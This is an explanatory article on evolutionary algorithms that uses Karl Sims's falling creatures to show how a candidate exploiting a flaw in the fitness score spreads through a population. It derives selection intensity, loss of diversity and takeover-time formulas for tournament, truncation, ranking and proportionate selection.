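# Selection pressure, takeover time and the spread of a discovered loophole through an evolving population

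## Populations, scores and loopholes

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search procedure modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions (robot designs, schedules, short programs), gives each one a numerical score, copies the high scorers with random changes and discards most of the rest. After enough rounds, the population usually scores far better than it did at the start, although nobody has specified how to build a good candidate. Researchers call the score *fitness*. *Selection pressure* is how strongly the algorithm favours high scorers when choosing which candidates reproduce or survive.

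High-scoring candidates get copied even when they score highly for the wrong reason. If one member of the population happens to exploit a flaw in the scoring, its descendants may replace all the others within a few generations, which researchers call a takeover. The population may also lose the variety it needed to solve the real problem, which they call premature convergence. Whether and how quickly this happens depends on settings that are easy to choose and then forget.

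### One generation

Suppose the task is to make a legged robot walk, and the score is the distance it covers before it falls. The example comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from people who run evolutionary searches. The evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random controllers, the programs that drive the legs. It runs each controller in a simulator and records the distance. It then picks parents, with a bias towards controllers that covered more distance, copies them, makes random changes to the copies, and replaces some or all of the old population with the results. These steps make up one generation, and the algorithm repeats them until the scores are good enough or the computing budget runs out.

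The random changes come from mutation and recombination. Mutation alters a single copy, for example by slightly changing a number, deleting an instruction or adding a joint. Recombination builds a child from parts of two or more parents, which might combine one parent's good front legs with another's good back legs. Neither operation uses the score to decide what to change, so a child of the best walker may walk further than its parent, or it may have lost what made the parent good.

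How many copies each candidate gets depends on the selection rule, and four rules cover most of what practitioners use.

Under proportionate selection, a candidate's chance of filling each parent slot is its score divided by the population's total score. A candidate with twice the average score therefore gets two copies on average.

Ranking selection sorts the population from best to worst by score and gives each individual copies according to its rank. The top individual therefore gets the same number of copies whether its score is slightly higher than the next one or a thousand times higher.

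Tournament selection draws a few candidates at random, copies the best one, and repeats until every parent slot is full. The number drawn, often two, is called the tournament size. Larger tournaments favour high scorers more strongly.

Truncation selection lets only a fixed top share of the population reproduce and gives every candidate in that share the same chance to do so. If the share is a fifth and the population is 1,000, the best 200 candidates become parents and the other 800 leave no descendants.

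In 1991 Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, worked out how fast the best candidate multiplies under proportionate, ranking and tournament selection. Truncation selection is closer to what a livestock breeder does. It is also common after breeding, when there are more children than places in the population. *Evolutionary Computing*, a set of lecture slides adapted from a textbook by Eiben and Smith, gives seven children per place as the traditional setting and about three as the more recent one. If only children compete for the places, a seventh of them survive under the first setting and about a third under the second.

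The slides also distinguish two ways of managing the population. In the generational model, the children replace all of the parents at once. In the steady-state model, the algorithm breeds one child at a time and removes one existing candidate to make room, so a population of 1,000 needs 1,000 births to match the breeding in one generation of the generational model. Genitor, the steady-state algorithm that Goldberg and Deb analysed, picks parents by rank and always removes the candidate with the worst score.

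A new top scorer is much safer under Genitor's rule than under generational replacement. Generational replacement discards the original after one round whatever its score, and its line continues only if the selection rule picked it as a parent and the copies still work. Genitor's rule removes the worst candidates, so, as Goldberg and Deb point out, the best candidate loses no copies until they dominate the population.

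Many generational algorithms get the same safety from elitism, a rule that always carries the best candidate into the next generation unchanged. Designers add it because a search can otherwise find an excellent solution and then lose it through an unlucky draw or a bad mutation. But "best" here means highest-scoring, so elitism also preserves a candidate that gets the top score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

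### The score and the goal

Selection acts on the score, which is only a proxy for what the designer wants. The designer wants a robot that walks, and chose distance covered before falling as the score because it seemed likely to increase as walking improved. Eiben and Smith rightly describe the evaluation function as a heuristic estimate of solution quality. The estimate may not hold for candidates unlike any the designer had in mind when choosing it, and a search that makes thousands of random changes produces many such candidates.

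Karl Sims encountered this problem in the early 1990s, in one of the best-known projects in the field. He evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that applied forces at the joints. Body and control system evolved together, so the search could produce almost any shape. For movement on land, he scored each creature on its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues (Sims is one of the co-authors), he hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motions. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and they moved by falling over. Falling converted their initial height into speed, and some somersaulted to carry the motion further.

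A simple model shows why falling over scores so well. It treats the creature as an upright pole that topples about its foot without slipping, so its centre of mass moves horizontally by half the pole's height. If ground velocity means the horizontal velocity of the centre of mass, the average over ten seconds is the height divided by twenty, and a pole twice as tall scores twice as much. Among creatures that already fell over, any mutation that made the body slightly taller therefore raised the score. To crawl, a creature needs parts of the right shape and a network that moves them in the right order, and a creature with only half of this may score nothing. Real creatures were more complicated than poles, but the model shows how the scoring could lead a population towards falling by small steps, without one lucky mutation.

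A loophole is a flaw in the score that lets a candidate score highly without serving the goal. In Sims's case, the score counted a creature's velocity from any source, including a fall from its starting height. An exploit is a candidate that uses the loophole, or the heritable trait that lets it do so, here a tall, stiff body. An honest solution is a candidate whose score comes from doing the intended task, such as a creature that shuffles along under its own power, however slowly. None of these terms implies intent. The falling creatures became common only because their ancestors scored highly.

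Sims closed the loophole by giving each creature time to settle at the start of the simulation, so that any fall from its initial height happened before scoring began. Tall bodies were still possible, but height alone no longer improved a creature's score.

According to Lehman and colleagues, the most common way evolution surprises the people who run it is probably by optimizing a target that differs from the one they intended. They say exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the real goal, which fits the pole example. But their evidence is limited because they asked for stories on the field's mailing lists and chose from 90 submissions, and people send in stories about exploits that became impossible to miss. If an exploit appeared in a single candidate and died out the next generation, probably nobody was watching. The account of Sims's creatures also describes what they became,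 but not how many fell over in each generation. This collection of stories is good evidence that loopholes exist and that search finds them, but much weaker evidence about how they spread.

### One exploit among 1,000

Suppose a population has 1,000 candidates, of which 999 are honest attempts of varying quality. A mutation has just turned the remaining one into an exploit that outscores all the others. The score contains no noise, and nobody has noticed the exploit.

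The population size is realistic. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (Boldi, Bao and colleagues, 2023) used populations of 1,000 to evolve small programs that had to produce given outputs from given inputs. Starting with a single copy is also standard. Goldberg and Deb began some of their simulations with one copy of the best candidate, in populations of 200 and 256, and applied only selection, with no mutation or recombination to alter the copies.

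Under three of the four selection rules, it makes no difference how far the exploit outscores the other solutions. Ranking puts it at the top of the list, it wins every tournament it is drawn for, and truncation keeps it because it is above the cutoff. These rules treat an exploit that scores 101 when the best legitimate solution scores 100 exactly as they treat one that scores a million.

Proportionate selection is the exception, because the size of an exploit's score strongly affects how fast it spreads. If the honest candidates average 50 points, an exploit scoring 101 can expect about two copies among the 1,000 parent slots of the next generation. An exploit scoring a million can expect about 950, which nearly completes the takeover in a single step. Loopholes can produce such extreme scores. An honest walker is limited by what legs can do, but a candidate that triggers an arithmetic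 error in the simulator may have no such limit. When all the scores are close together, as *Evolutionary Computing* notes they tend to be late in a run, proportionate selection barely favors the leader, and a slightly better exploit would spread slowly.

The exploit's expected number of copies is only an average. A single candidate may get fewer copies, or none, and any copies it does get go through mutation and recombination before they are scored. The exploit makes up only 0.1 per cent of the population at this point, and it may fail to spread even though it scores highly and the selection rule favours high scores.

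### Filling, staying and being found again

A later report that the exploit "took over" in this search could mean any of three things, which people often confuse.

It could mean that the exploit filled the population, with its share rising from one candidate in 1,000 to all or nearly all of them. This is a claim about growth within one run, and checking it requires counting exploits in each generation. The graph most people look at, the best score in each generation, can't show this growth. With elitism switched on, that curve jumps when the exploit appears and never comes down, and it looks the same whether the population contains one copy or a thousand. The best candidate saved at the end of the run isn't enough evidence either, because it can be an exploit even when almost none of the other candidates are.

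It could mean that the exploit was still the most common type fifty or five hundred generations later. Filling the population doesn't guarantee this. Selection removed the honest candidates because they had lower scores, and it will remove the exploit in the same way if something with a higher score appears. The replacement might be an honest solution, if really doing the task scores higher than the loophole. It might also be a better exploit, in which case the designer is no better off, and a record that tracks only the first exploit will show a misleading recovery. Mutation also keeps breaking copies of the exploit, and the designer may notice that the creatures are falling over and change how they are scored.

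Or it could mean that the search finds the exploit again when the designer starts over from a fresh random population. Here the selection rule matters much less, because selection can't multiply a candidate that doesn't exist yet. The outcome depends mainly on how many changes separate an ordinary candidate from a working exploit, and how many candidates the search tries. Selection helps only where a partial version already scores higher, as a slightly taller pole does. How often exploits recur varies even within one collection of published accounts. Lehman and colleagues write that one set of jumping experiments "occasionally" produced motionless towers, while robots in a video game "consistently" evolved a wiggle that took them up vertical walls.

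Researchers have to repeat the whole search many times to test whether an exploit recurs. Boldi and colleagues made 50 runs for each problem and setting, though their purpose was to count successes. Even with 50 runs, an exploit that turns up in one run out of twenty has about an 8 per cent chance of never appearing. A large population is no substitute for repeated runs, because if an exploit arises once and then fills the population, all 1,000 copies descend from the same parent and count as a single discovery.

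## How selection pressure is set and measured

Once one individual in the population has an exploit, the selection rule and its setting largely determine how fast the exploit spreads. A designer can raise the selection pressure by using larger tournaments or a stricter cutoff, but researchers use the term "selection pressure" for at least three different quantities.

Selection intensity is the rise in mean score from one round of selection, measured in standard deviations of the score before selection. The growth factor is the expected number of copies that a rare best candidate leaves in the next generation. Loss of diversity is the share of candidates that leave no copies. A larger tournament usually raises all three, but they can indicate very different levels of selection pressure when the population contains an exploit.

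### Selection intensity

Suppose a population's scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the selected parents have a mean of 55.6. The parents' mean is 0.56 standard deviations above the population's, so the selection intensity is 0.56. Dividing by the standard deviation lets a designer compare searches that score in different units, such as metres and points, as long as the scores have the same kind of distribution. The usual assumption is a normal distribution.

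In *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, Miller and Goldberg modelled tournaments using order statistics, the values in a random sample ranked by size. In a tournament of size s, each parent is the best of s random draws from the population. If scores are normally distributed, the selection intensity is therefore the expected maximum of s draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

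Write Φ(x) for the probability that one draw falls below x, and φ(x) for the height of the bell curve at x. The maximum falls below x only if all s draws do, which has probability Φ(x)^s. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and averaging x over that density gives the intensity:

I = ∫ x · s · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(s−1) dx

Selection intensity can be calculated by hand for a tournament of two, but most other sizes need a computer. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them. For two standard normal draws, the sum averages zero and the gap averages 2/√π, so the intensity is 1/√π, or about 0.56. It is about 1.03 for a tournament of four, 1.35 for seven and 1.77 for sixteen. The gains shrink quickly as tournaments grow. Going from two to four adds 0.47, while going from seven to sixteen adds only 0.41.

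Truncation is simpler. If the top share T reproduces, the parents are all the candidates above some cut z, and their mean is the integral of x · φ(x) from z upwards, divided by T. The slope of φ(x) is −x · φ(x), so that integral is just φ(z), and

I = φ(z) / T

When the top half reproduces, the cut is at the mean, where the standard normal curve has height 0.399. Dividing that height by the fraction selected, 0.5, gives an intensity of 0.80. The intensity is 1.40 when the top fifth reproduces and about 1.755 when the top tenth does.

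Miller and Goldberg checked their model on onemax, a toy problem in which each candidate is a string of 0s and 1s, scored by its number of 1s. A random string of 100 bits scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. One round of two-way tournaments should therefore select parents with a mean score of about 52.8, and one round of seven-way tournaments about 56.8. They report that the model accurately predicted the speed of convergence over a wide range of tournament sizes.

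They also extended the model to scores that contain random error. Suppose the error in the onemax example has a standard deviation of 5, the same as the true scores. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 7.1, and the winner of a binary tournament scores an average of 4.0 points above the mean. Half of that lead comes from random error, so the parents average only about two more 1s than the population, instead of 2.8.

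### Copies of the best candidate

For rules that use only rank, the growth factor can be calculated without assuming a shape for the distribution. To fill n parent slots, tournament selection makes n × s random draws, each with a 1/n chance of picking the best candidate. The best candidate therefore enters about s tournaments, wins them all and gets about s copies. Under truncation, the top T × n candidates share n slots equally, so each can expect 1/T copies. These figures hold only while the best candidate is rare. Once its copies are common, they compete with one another, and when they make up half the population, binary tournaments multiply their number by only 1.5.

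Removing candidates also creates selection pressure, which the rule for choosing parents doesn't show. Genitor, for example, is a steady-state algorithm that breeds one child at a time and deletes the worst candidate. Goldberg and Deb describe its parent selection by a number c₀, the expected copies of the top-ranked candidate in a full round of births, which ranges from 1 (no preference) to 2. In a population of n, each birth multiplies the best candidate's family by about 1 + c₀/n. New members can breed immediately, so over n births, or one generation, the family grows by a factor of about e^c₀. With c₀ = 2, that factor is 7.4, slightly more than a seven-way tournament gives. Even with c₀ = 1, when Genitor picks parents at random, the family grows 2.7-fold per generation because Genitor always deletes the worst candidate.

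### Candidates that leave no copy

Blickle and Thiele (1995) derived the selection intensity and loss of diversity for tournament, truncation, ranking and proportionate selection. They estimated the loss for binary tournaments at 0.25. Motoki later calculated 0.43 for large populations in *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes*. The figures differ because the two calculations count different things.

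Let x be the share of the population that a candidate outscores, so x is 0 for the worst and 1 for the best. In binary tournaments, a candidate enters two contests on average and wins each with probability x, so it receives 2x copies on average. Candidates in the bottom half therefore average less than one copy each. Their expected share of the population falls from a half to a quarter, because a parent comes from the bottom half only if both contestants do. Blickle and Thiele's estimate of 0.25 is this drop, found by comparing the distribution before selection with the expected distribution after it.

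But a candidate can't leave half a copy. With independent draws, a candidate that expects 2x copies gets none at all with probability close to e^(−2x). Averaging this over all values of x gives

(1 − e^(−2)) / 2 ≈ 0.432

The earlier estimate counts no loss for the median candidate, which has an expected count of exactly one copy, yet that candidate gets no copies about 37 per cent of the time. Even the best candidate gets none about 14 per cent of the time. Motoki also simulated the selection step repeatedly. With a population of 50, the average loss was 0.426, against 0.429 from his exact formula, so the formula describes independent tournaments better than the earlier estimate does.

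The earlier figure is still correct for a different sampling method. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) uses Blickle and Thiele's formula for ranking with stochastic universal sampling. This method lays the candidates along a line, gives each a segment as long as its expected number of copies, and picks parents with equally spaced markers after one random offset. Each candidate gets its expected number of copies, rounded up or down. A candidate whose expected number is at least one therefore always gets a copy, so only candidates in the bottom half can be lost. At the strongest linear setting, the loss is exactly 0.25.

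Tournaments can also eliminate fewer candidates if the algorithm draws contestants without replacement, so that every candidate enters exactly s contests. In binary tournaments (s = 2), a candidate leaves no copies only if it loses both contests. For a candidate that outscores a fraction x of the population, the probability of this is (1 − x)², which averages to one third over the whole population. An exploit with the top score always gets exactly two copies, although mutation may still break them.

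Chance alone causes a large part of the measured loss. If an algorithm fills 1,000 slots by picking candidates at random, about 37 per cent of the candidates still get no copy. Gulayeva and colleagues isolated this effect by giving every candidate the same score and applying only selection. Under proportionate selection with independent draws, populations of 100 became uniform after about 205 generations on average, and populations of 400 after about 818. With universal sampling, no population became uniform within 100,000 generations. Loss of variety therefore isn't evidence of strong selection, or of an exploit, unless someone has also checked what chance alone would do over the same number of generations.

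The name "loss of diversity" is also slightly misleading, because the measure counts candidates rather than kinds of candidate. Motoki explains that the real loss of genetic variety depends on how genes are arranged in the population beforehand, and a measure for comparing selection rules should not depend on that. If all 1,000 candidates are identical, every tournament winner is effectively random, so the loss of diversity is still about 0.37 even though no variety disappears.

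### Matching a tournament to a truncation fraction

The table below lists both rules in order of intensity. The intensities come from the two formulas for normally distributed scores, and the losses from Motoki's formulas for large populations with independent draws.

| Setting | Selection intensity | Growth factor | Loss of diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, s = 2 | 0.564 | 2 | 43% |
| Truncation, T = 0.65 | 0.570 | 1.5 | 49% |
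| Truncation, T = 0.5 | 0.798 | 2 | 57% |
| Tournament, s = 3 | 0.846 | 3 | 50% |
| Tournament, s = 4 | 1.029 | 4 | 56% |
| Truncation, T = 0.35 | 1.058 | 2.9 | 67% |
| Truncation, T = 0.3 | 1.159 | 3.3 | 71% |
| Tournament, s = 5 | 1.163 | 5 | 61% |
| Tournament, s = 7 | 1.352 | 7 | 67% |
| Truncation, T = 0.2 | 1.400 | 5 | 80% |
| Tournament, s = 10 | 1.539 | 10 | 73% |
| Truncation, T = 0.15 | 1.554 | 6.7 | 85% |
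| Truncation, T = 0.1 | 1.755 | 10 | 90% |
| Tournament, s = 16 | 1.766 | 16 | 80% |

A five-way tournament and truncation to the top 30 per cent have almost the same intensity, so they improve the average of an ordinary population equally fast. But the tournament gives the best candidate five copies, while truncation gives it 3.3, the same as every other survivor. A designer who replaces one rule with the other to keep the same pressure therefore changes an exploit's early growth by about a third. Truncation also removes every candidate below the cut, whereas a mediocre candidate can survive a tournament by drawing weak opponents.

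The same formula applies to truncation after breeding. The older convention of seven children per place keeps a seventh of the children, which gives an intensity of about 1.58, roughly that of an eleven-way tournament. The newer convention of about three children per place gives 1.09, between the intensities of four-way and five-way tournaments. The growth factors are seven and three, lower than those of tournaments with similar intensity.

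These comparisons are possible because the rules are simple. Hernandez, Lalejini and Ofria (2022) note in *Diagnostic metrics for characterizing selection schemes* that such approximations are difficult to find for more sophisticated rules, so they measured six rules on hand-built test problems. Their results confirmed that tournament and truncation selection emphasize exploitation, which in this field means improving on what already scores well. The term does not refer to loopholes, although it does describe how a loophole spreads.

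### Binary tournaments and linear ranking

Goldberg and Deb show that linear ranking and binary tournaments have the same expected result, even though ranking sorts the whole population and a binary tournament compares only two candidates. Their proof uses a softened tournament in which the better candidate wins with probability p, between a half and one.

Pick any score as a threshold, and let P be the share of the population at or above it. A parent comes from this upper group in two ways. Both contestants may belong to it, which has probability P², or exactly one may, which has probability 2P(1 − P), and that one must then win. The group's expected share among the parents is therefore

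P² + 2pP(1 − P) = 2pP − (2p − 1)P²

In linear ranking, the expected number of copies falls along a straight line from c₀ for the top candidate to 2 − c₀ for the bottom one. Adding up the copies that go to the top share P of the population gives

c₀P − (c₀ − 1)P²

The expressions for a two-candidate tournament and linear ranking are identical when c₀ = 2p, where p is the probability that the better candidate wins and c₀ is the leader's expected number of copies. They match at every threshold, so the two methods give the same expected distribution of parents, not just the same mean. Blickle and Thiele also prove this equivalence. When the better candidate always wins, the tournament matches the steepest linear ranking, in which the leader expects two copies. At p = 0.75 the leader expects 1.5 copies, and at p = 0.5 there is no selection. For normally distributed scores, the selection intensity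 is (2p − 1)/√π, which falls from 0.56 at p = 1 to 0.28 at p = 0.75.

The two rules are equivalent only in expectation. With independent draws, both lose about 43 per cent of candidates at full strength. If linear ranking uses universal sampling instead, the loss falls to 25 per cent and the leader is certain to get its two copies, or nearly certain in a finite population. The sampling method can therefore matter for a new exploit that exists in only one copy, even when the expected growth is identical.

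Linear ranking can't produce a growth factor above two, because the lowest-ranked candidate would then need a negative number of copies. Exponential ranking removes this limit by making each candidate's chance of selection a fixed fraction c of the chance of the candidate ranked just above it. Motoki cites earlier findings that exponential ranking behaves almost like a tournament of size s if the population size n is large and c = (1 − 1/n)^s. For example, when n = 200 and s = 4, c is about 0.98, and Motoki's tables give a loss of 52 per cent for exponential ranking and 56 per cent for the tournament.

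### When the best candidate is an outlier

The normal model works for a population of honest attempts that differ by many small improvements, but it poorly describes one that contains an exploit. Among 1,000 normally distributed scores, the best is typically a little over three standard deviations above the mean. An exploit that triggers an arithmetic error might score thousands of standard deviations above the mean.

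Suppose a population has 999 honest candidates, whose scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and one exploit that scores 101. Binary tournaments still have an intensity of about 0.56, because one candidate with that score barely changes the totals. If the exploit instead scores a million, the population's standard deviation rises from about 10 to about 31,600. The exploit still gets two copies on average, and the extra copy raises the mean by about 1,000 points, which is only 0.03 of the new standard deviation. The intensity therefore falls by a factor of almost twenty, although the algorithm's settings, the order of the candidates and the exploit's expected growth are unchanged.

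Selection intensity, the rise in the mean score divided by the standard deviation, can be low even when an exploit is spreading quickly. Suppose one of n candidates has an exploit that puts it d points ahead of the others, and its growth factor is g. Its extra copies raise the mean by (g − 1)d/n. When d is very large, nearly all the variation in the population comes from the exploit, so the standard deviation is about d/√n. The intensity is then about (g − 1)/√n, regardless of d. With 1,000 candidates, even a seven-way tournament has an intensity of only about 0.19. Anyone monitoring intensity could conclude that selection had nearly stopped just as an exploit began to multiply, so the growth factor is the better measure for detecting exploits.

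Proportionate selection reacts in the opposite way. Each candidate's chance of selection is proportional to its score, so the parents' mean score is the sum of the squared scores divided by the sum of the scores. This equals the old mean plus the variance divided by the old mean. The intensity is therefore the standard deviation divided by the mean, whatever the distribution. For the honest candidates alone, it is 10/50, or 0.2. With the million-point exploit, it is about 30, which matches the roughly 950 parent slots the exploit would take in one generation.

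The formula also shows that adding a constant to every score weakens proportionate selection. If the designer adds 1,000 points to every score, perhaps as a bonus for running without a crash, the order of the candidates doesn't change, but the honest population's intensity drops from 0.2 to below 0.01. An exploit's score rises from 101 to 1,101, but its expected number of copies falls from two to 1.05. Under tournament, ranking and truncation selection, the expected number of copies would not change.

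Goldberg and Deb favor ranking because it keeps selection pressure even and controllable throughout a run. This advantage is less clear when the score is flawed. Selection rules that use only the order of scores prevent a million-point exploit from filling the population in one step, but they also let an exploit that beats its best legitimate rival by a single point spread just as fast. Under proportionate selection, an exploit that scores 101 in a population where every other individual scores 100 produces an average of only 1.01 copies.

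Under truncation selection, neither the size of a candidate's lead nor its rank among the survivors affects how many copies it gets. If the top fifth of 1,000 candidates reproduces, the exploit and the candidate in 200th place each get five copies on average. The exploit pulls ahead of the other survivors only in later generations, as the cutoff rises and removes some of their descendants.

Ignoring the size of a lead matters most when an exploit works only occasionally. In *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*, Goschin, Littman and Ackley prove that when scores vary between evaluations and the population is infinite, proportionate selection optimizes the expected score, while truncation optimizes order statistics, which depend on where scores fall in the ranking. Suppose an exploit scores a million in one evaluation out of a hundred and zero in the rest. Truncation to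 the top fifth gives it an expected five copies when it works and none otherwise, an average of 0.05. Proportionate selection in the population of 1,000 gives it an average of about 9.5 copies, all from the evaluations in which it works.

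## Takeover time: how fast one exploit fills a population

Takeover time covers an exploit's whole spread, from one copy to a full population, while the growth factor describes the spread only when the exploit is rare. Goldberg and Deb introduced the idea by modeling a search with selection but no mutation or recombination. Their population has a fixed size of n candidates and starts with a single copy of the best one. The takeover time, t*, is the number of generations until n − 1 of the candidates are copies of the best one.

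They stop at n − 1 because they work with expected shares. Under most rules, the expected share of the other candidates shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Once it has fallen to 1/n, only one of them remains on average. Rudolph, in *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules*, uses a slightly different definition, the average number of rounds until every candidate is a copy of the best. This average includes the effects of chance, and he calculates it exactly for some steady-state rules.

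### Tournaments

Let Q be the share of the population that doesn't have the exploit. An exploit wins any tournament it enters, so a parent lacks the exploit only if all s contestants do. The probability of this is Q multiplied by itself s times, which gives the expected share in the next generation:

Q(t+1) = Q(t)^s

Each round raises Q to the power s again, so after t rounds the original share has been raised to the power s^t. It starts at 1 − 1/n, so

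Q(t) = (1 − 1/n)^(s^t)

The takeover is complete when Q falls to 1/n. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives s^t* × ln(1 − 1/n) = −ln n. In a large population, ln(1 − 1/n) is very close to −1/n, so s^t* is about n ln n. Taking logarithms again gives

t* ≈ (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

For a population of 1,000, the numerator is 8.84, so takeover lasts about 12.8 generations with binary tournaments, 6.4 with four-way, 4.5 with seven-way and 3.2 with sixteen-way. The 12.8 means that the exploit's expected share of the population passes the takeover threshold between generations 12 and 13.

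Takeover time is inversely proportional to the logarithm of tournament size, so squaring the tournament size halves the takeover time. Increasing the tournament from two contestants to four makes an exploit spread twice as fast, and doubling the speed again requires sixteen contestants.

A larger population gives little protection against a rapid takeover. Increasing it from 1,000 candidates to a million raises the takeover time under binary tournaments only from 12.8 generations to 23.7. The search scores about 24 million candidates instead of 13,000, so it has many more chances to find something better. But a designer who checks the population once every 25 generations could miss the whole takeover at either size.

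This result doesn't depend on how widely the honest scores vary. Goldberg and Deb show that the same is true of ranking, because the best candidate's share in the next generation depends only on its current share.

For binary tournaments in which the better candidate doesn't always win, they replace the jumps between generations with a smooth rate of change. If the better candidate wins with probability p, this gives

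t* ≈ 2 ln(n − 1) / (2p − 1)

At p = 0.75, the takeover time for 1,000 candidates is 27.6 generations. Iterating the original equation gives nearly the same answer, with the expected number of copies of the exploit passing 999 between generations 27 and 28. Letting the worse candidate win a quarter of the time roughly doubles the takeover time. The same figures apply to linear ranking in which the top candidate receives an average of 1.5 copies.

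### Truncation

Under truncation to the top share T, an exploit always survives the cut while its copies fill less than that share. Each survivor leaves 1/T copies on average, so after t generations the exploit's share is

P(t) = (1/n) × (1/T)^t

Setting this equal to one gives

t* = ln n / ln(1/T)

With 1,000 candidates, the takeover takes about 10 generations if the top half reproduces and 3 if only the top tenth does.

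*Evolutionary Computing* credits an equivalent formula to Goldberg and Deb, but their paper doesn't analyse truncation, and later researchers extended their method to cover it. The version in the slides is ln λ / ln(λ/μ), where μ is the number of places in the population and λ is the number of children competing for them, so T = μ/λ.

When truncation follows breeding, this version counts takeover time from when one child among all those bred carries the exploit. With 1,000 places and seven children per place, takeover from one exploit among 7,000 children takes 4.5 generations. An exploit that already holds one of the 1,000 places needs 3.5. With three children per place, the corresponding figures are 7.3 and 6.3.

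The truncation formula has no ln ln n term because once exploits fill the surviving share, every parent is an exploit and the next generation contains nothing else. In tournaments, that term accounts for the extra time at the end, when a few honest candidates keep surviving because they meet only each other.

### Generation by generation

The table follows the exploit's expected share in a population of 1,000, starting from one copy.

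| Generation | Tournament, s = 2 | Tournament, s = 7 | Truncation, T = 0.5 | Truncation, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 5% | 0.4% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 29% | 0.8% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 91% | 1.6% | 100% |
| 5 | 3% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 8 | 23% | 100% | 26% | 100% |
| 9 | 40% | 100% | 51% | 100% |
| 10 | 64% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
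| 12 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under tournament selection, the exploit's share of the population follows an S-shaped curve over time. It stays near the bottom for several generations, rises steeply and then levels off. The slow start can be misleading, because the number of copies nearly doubles in every early generation under binary tournaments. Going from one copy to two changes only 0.1 per cent of the population, whereas the step from generation 8 to 9 changes about 17 per cent.

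The curve is also lopsided. Under binary tournaments, the exploit takes more than nine generations to reach half the population but only about three more to fill almost all of it. At generation 10, honest candidates make up 36 per cent of the population. That share is squared each generation, so it falls to 13 per cent and then to less than 2 per cent.

If a designer inspects ten randomly chosen candidates in each generation, binary tournaments give about a 27 per cent chance of seeing at least one exploit at generation 5 and a 92 per cent chance at generation 8, when exploits still make up less than a quarter of the population. With seven-way tournaments, the chance is 39 per cent at generation 2 and 97 per cent at generation 3. By generation 4, exploits already make up 91 per cent of the population, so a designer who looks only every fifth generation would probably see no exploits at first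 and then only exploits.

An exploit can spread quite differently under two selection settings with the same takeover time. Five-way tournaments and truncation to the top 30 per cent have almost the same selection intensity and similar takeover times, 5.5 and 5.7 generations respectively. At generation 4, however, the exploit holds about 47 per cent of the population under the tournament and 12 per cent under truncation. Truncation catches up because the exploit fills the rest of the population so abruptly. Under truncation, the designer would have more candidates without the exploit left to save halfway through, but less warning before they disappeared.

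### Proportionate selection

Under proportionate selection, takeover time depends on how much better the exploit scores. In the simplest case, every honest candidate has the same score and the exploit scores r times as much. If the exploit's share is P and the honest share is Q, their shares among the parents are in the ratio rP to Q. Each generation therefore multiplies the odds, P/Q, by r.

The odds start at 1 to n − 1 and finish at n − 1 to 1. They must rise by a factor of (n − 1)², so

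t* = 2 ln(n − 1) / ln r

In a population of 1,000 candidates, an exploit that scores 1.5 times as much as the honest candidates needs about 34 generations to take over. One that scores only 1 per cent more needs nearly 1,400. An exploit can take over in a single generation if it scores at least 999² (about a million) times as much, as it would if it triggered an arithmetic error that gave it a score billions of times higher than its rivals'.

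The odds grow at a constant rate, so this S-shaped curve is symmetrical. With r = 1.5, the exploit reaches half the population after 17 generations and spreads to the rest in another 17.

Adding a constant to every score therefore slows the takeover. If the honest candidates score 50 and the exploit scores 101, the exploit takes over in about 20 generations. Adding 1,000 points to every score increases that to 291 generations.

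In practice, honest candidates have different scores, and selection also makes more copies of the better ones. As the weakest disappear, the average score rises and the exploit's advantage shrinks. Goldberg and Deb modelled this effect by placing candidates evenly along a line from x = 0 for the worst to x = 1 for the best, and giving each a score of x^c. A larger c makes the scores rise more steeply near the top.

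In each generation, proportionate selection multiplies a candidate's share by its score and then rescales the shares so that they sum to one. After t generations, a candidate's share is therefore proportional to its original share times its score to the power t, which is x^(ct) in this model. The best candidate occupies the top slice of the line, with width 1/n. Dividing the area under x^(ct) in that slice by the area under the whole curve gives the best candidate's share:

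P(t) = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^(ct+1)

Setting P equal to 1 − 1/n, and again approximating ln(1 − 1/n) by −1/n, gives

t* ≈ (n ln n − 1) / c

For 1,000 candidates, takeover takes about 6,900 generations with c = 1 and about 690 with c = 10, compared with 12.8 for binary tournaments. Goldberg and Deb found nearly the same result for scores that grow exponentially along the line, with t* about (n ln n) / c.

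With c = 1, the best candidate in this model scores twice the average, so its expected number of copies is two after one generation. After two generations it is only three, because the average score has risen, and at first the candidate gains only about one copy per generation. It reaches half the population after about 690 generations, then takes more than 6,000 further generations to displace rivals whose scores are almost as high as its own.

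This result applies to loopholes that candidates can exploit to varying degrees, such as the advantage of being slightly taller in Karl Sims's simulation of falling creatures. It doesn't apply to an exploit that scores far above everything else. *Evolutionary Computing* gives λ ln λ as the takeover time for proportionate selection without this qualification. In *Contrasting Main Selection Methods in Genetic Algorithms*, Alfonso, Cesan and colleagues correctly attribute the result to the polynomial and exponential cases, but they also generalise it. A designer who took n ln n as a general rule could expect thousands of generations of warning about an exploit that takes over the population in one generation.

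Even for smooth gradients, the figure of 6,900 generations applies only to the expected shares. If the algorithm draws parents independently, chance alone makes a population of 1,000 equally good candidates uniform in roughly 2,000 generations. In a real run with independent draws, the population would probably become uniform long before generation 6,900, and the candidate that took over might not be the best one.

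### Genitor and the removal of the worst

An exploit fills a population quickly under Genitor because only the worst candidate is removed at each birth. The exploit's copies all survive until they fill the population, and new copies can become parents immediately.

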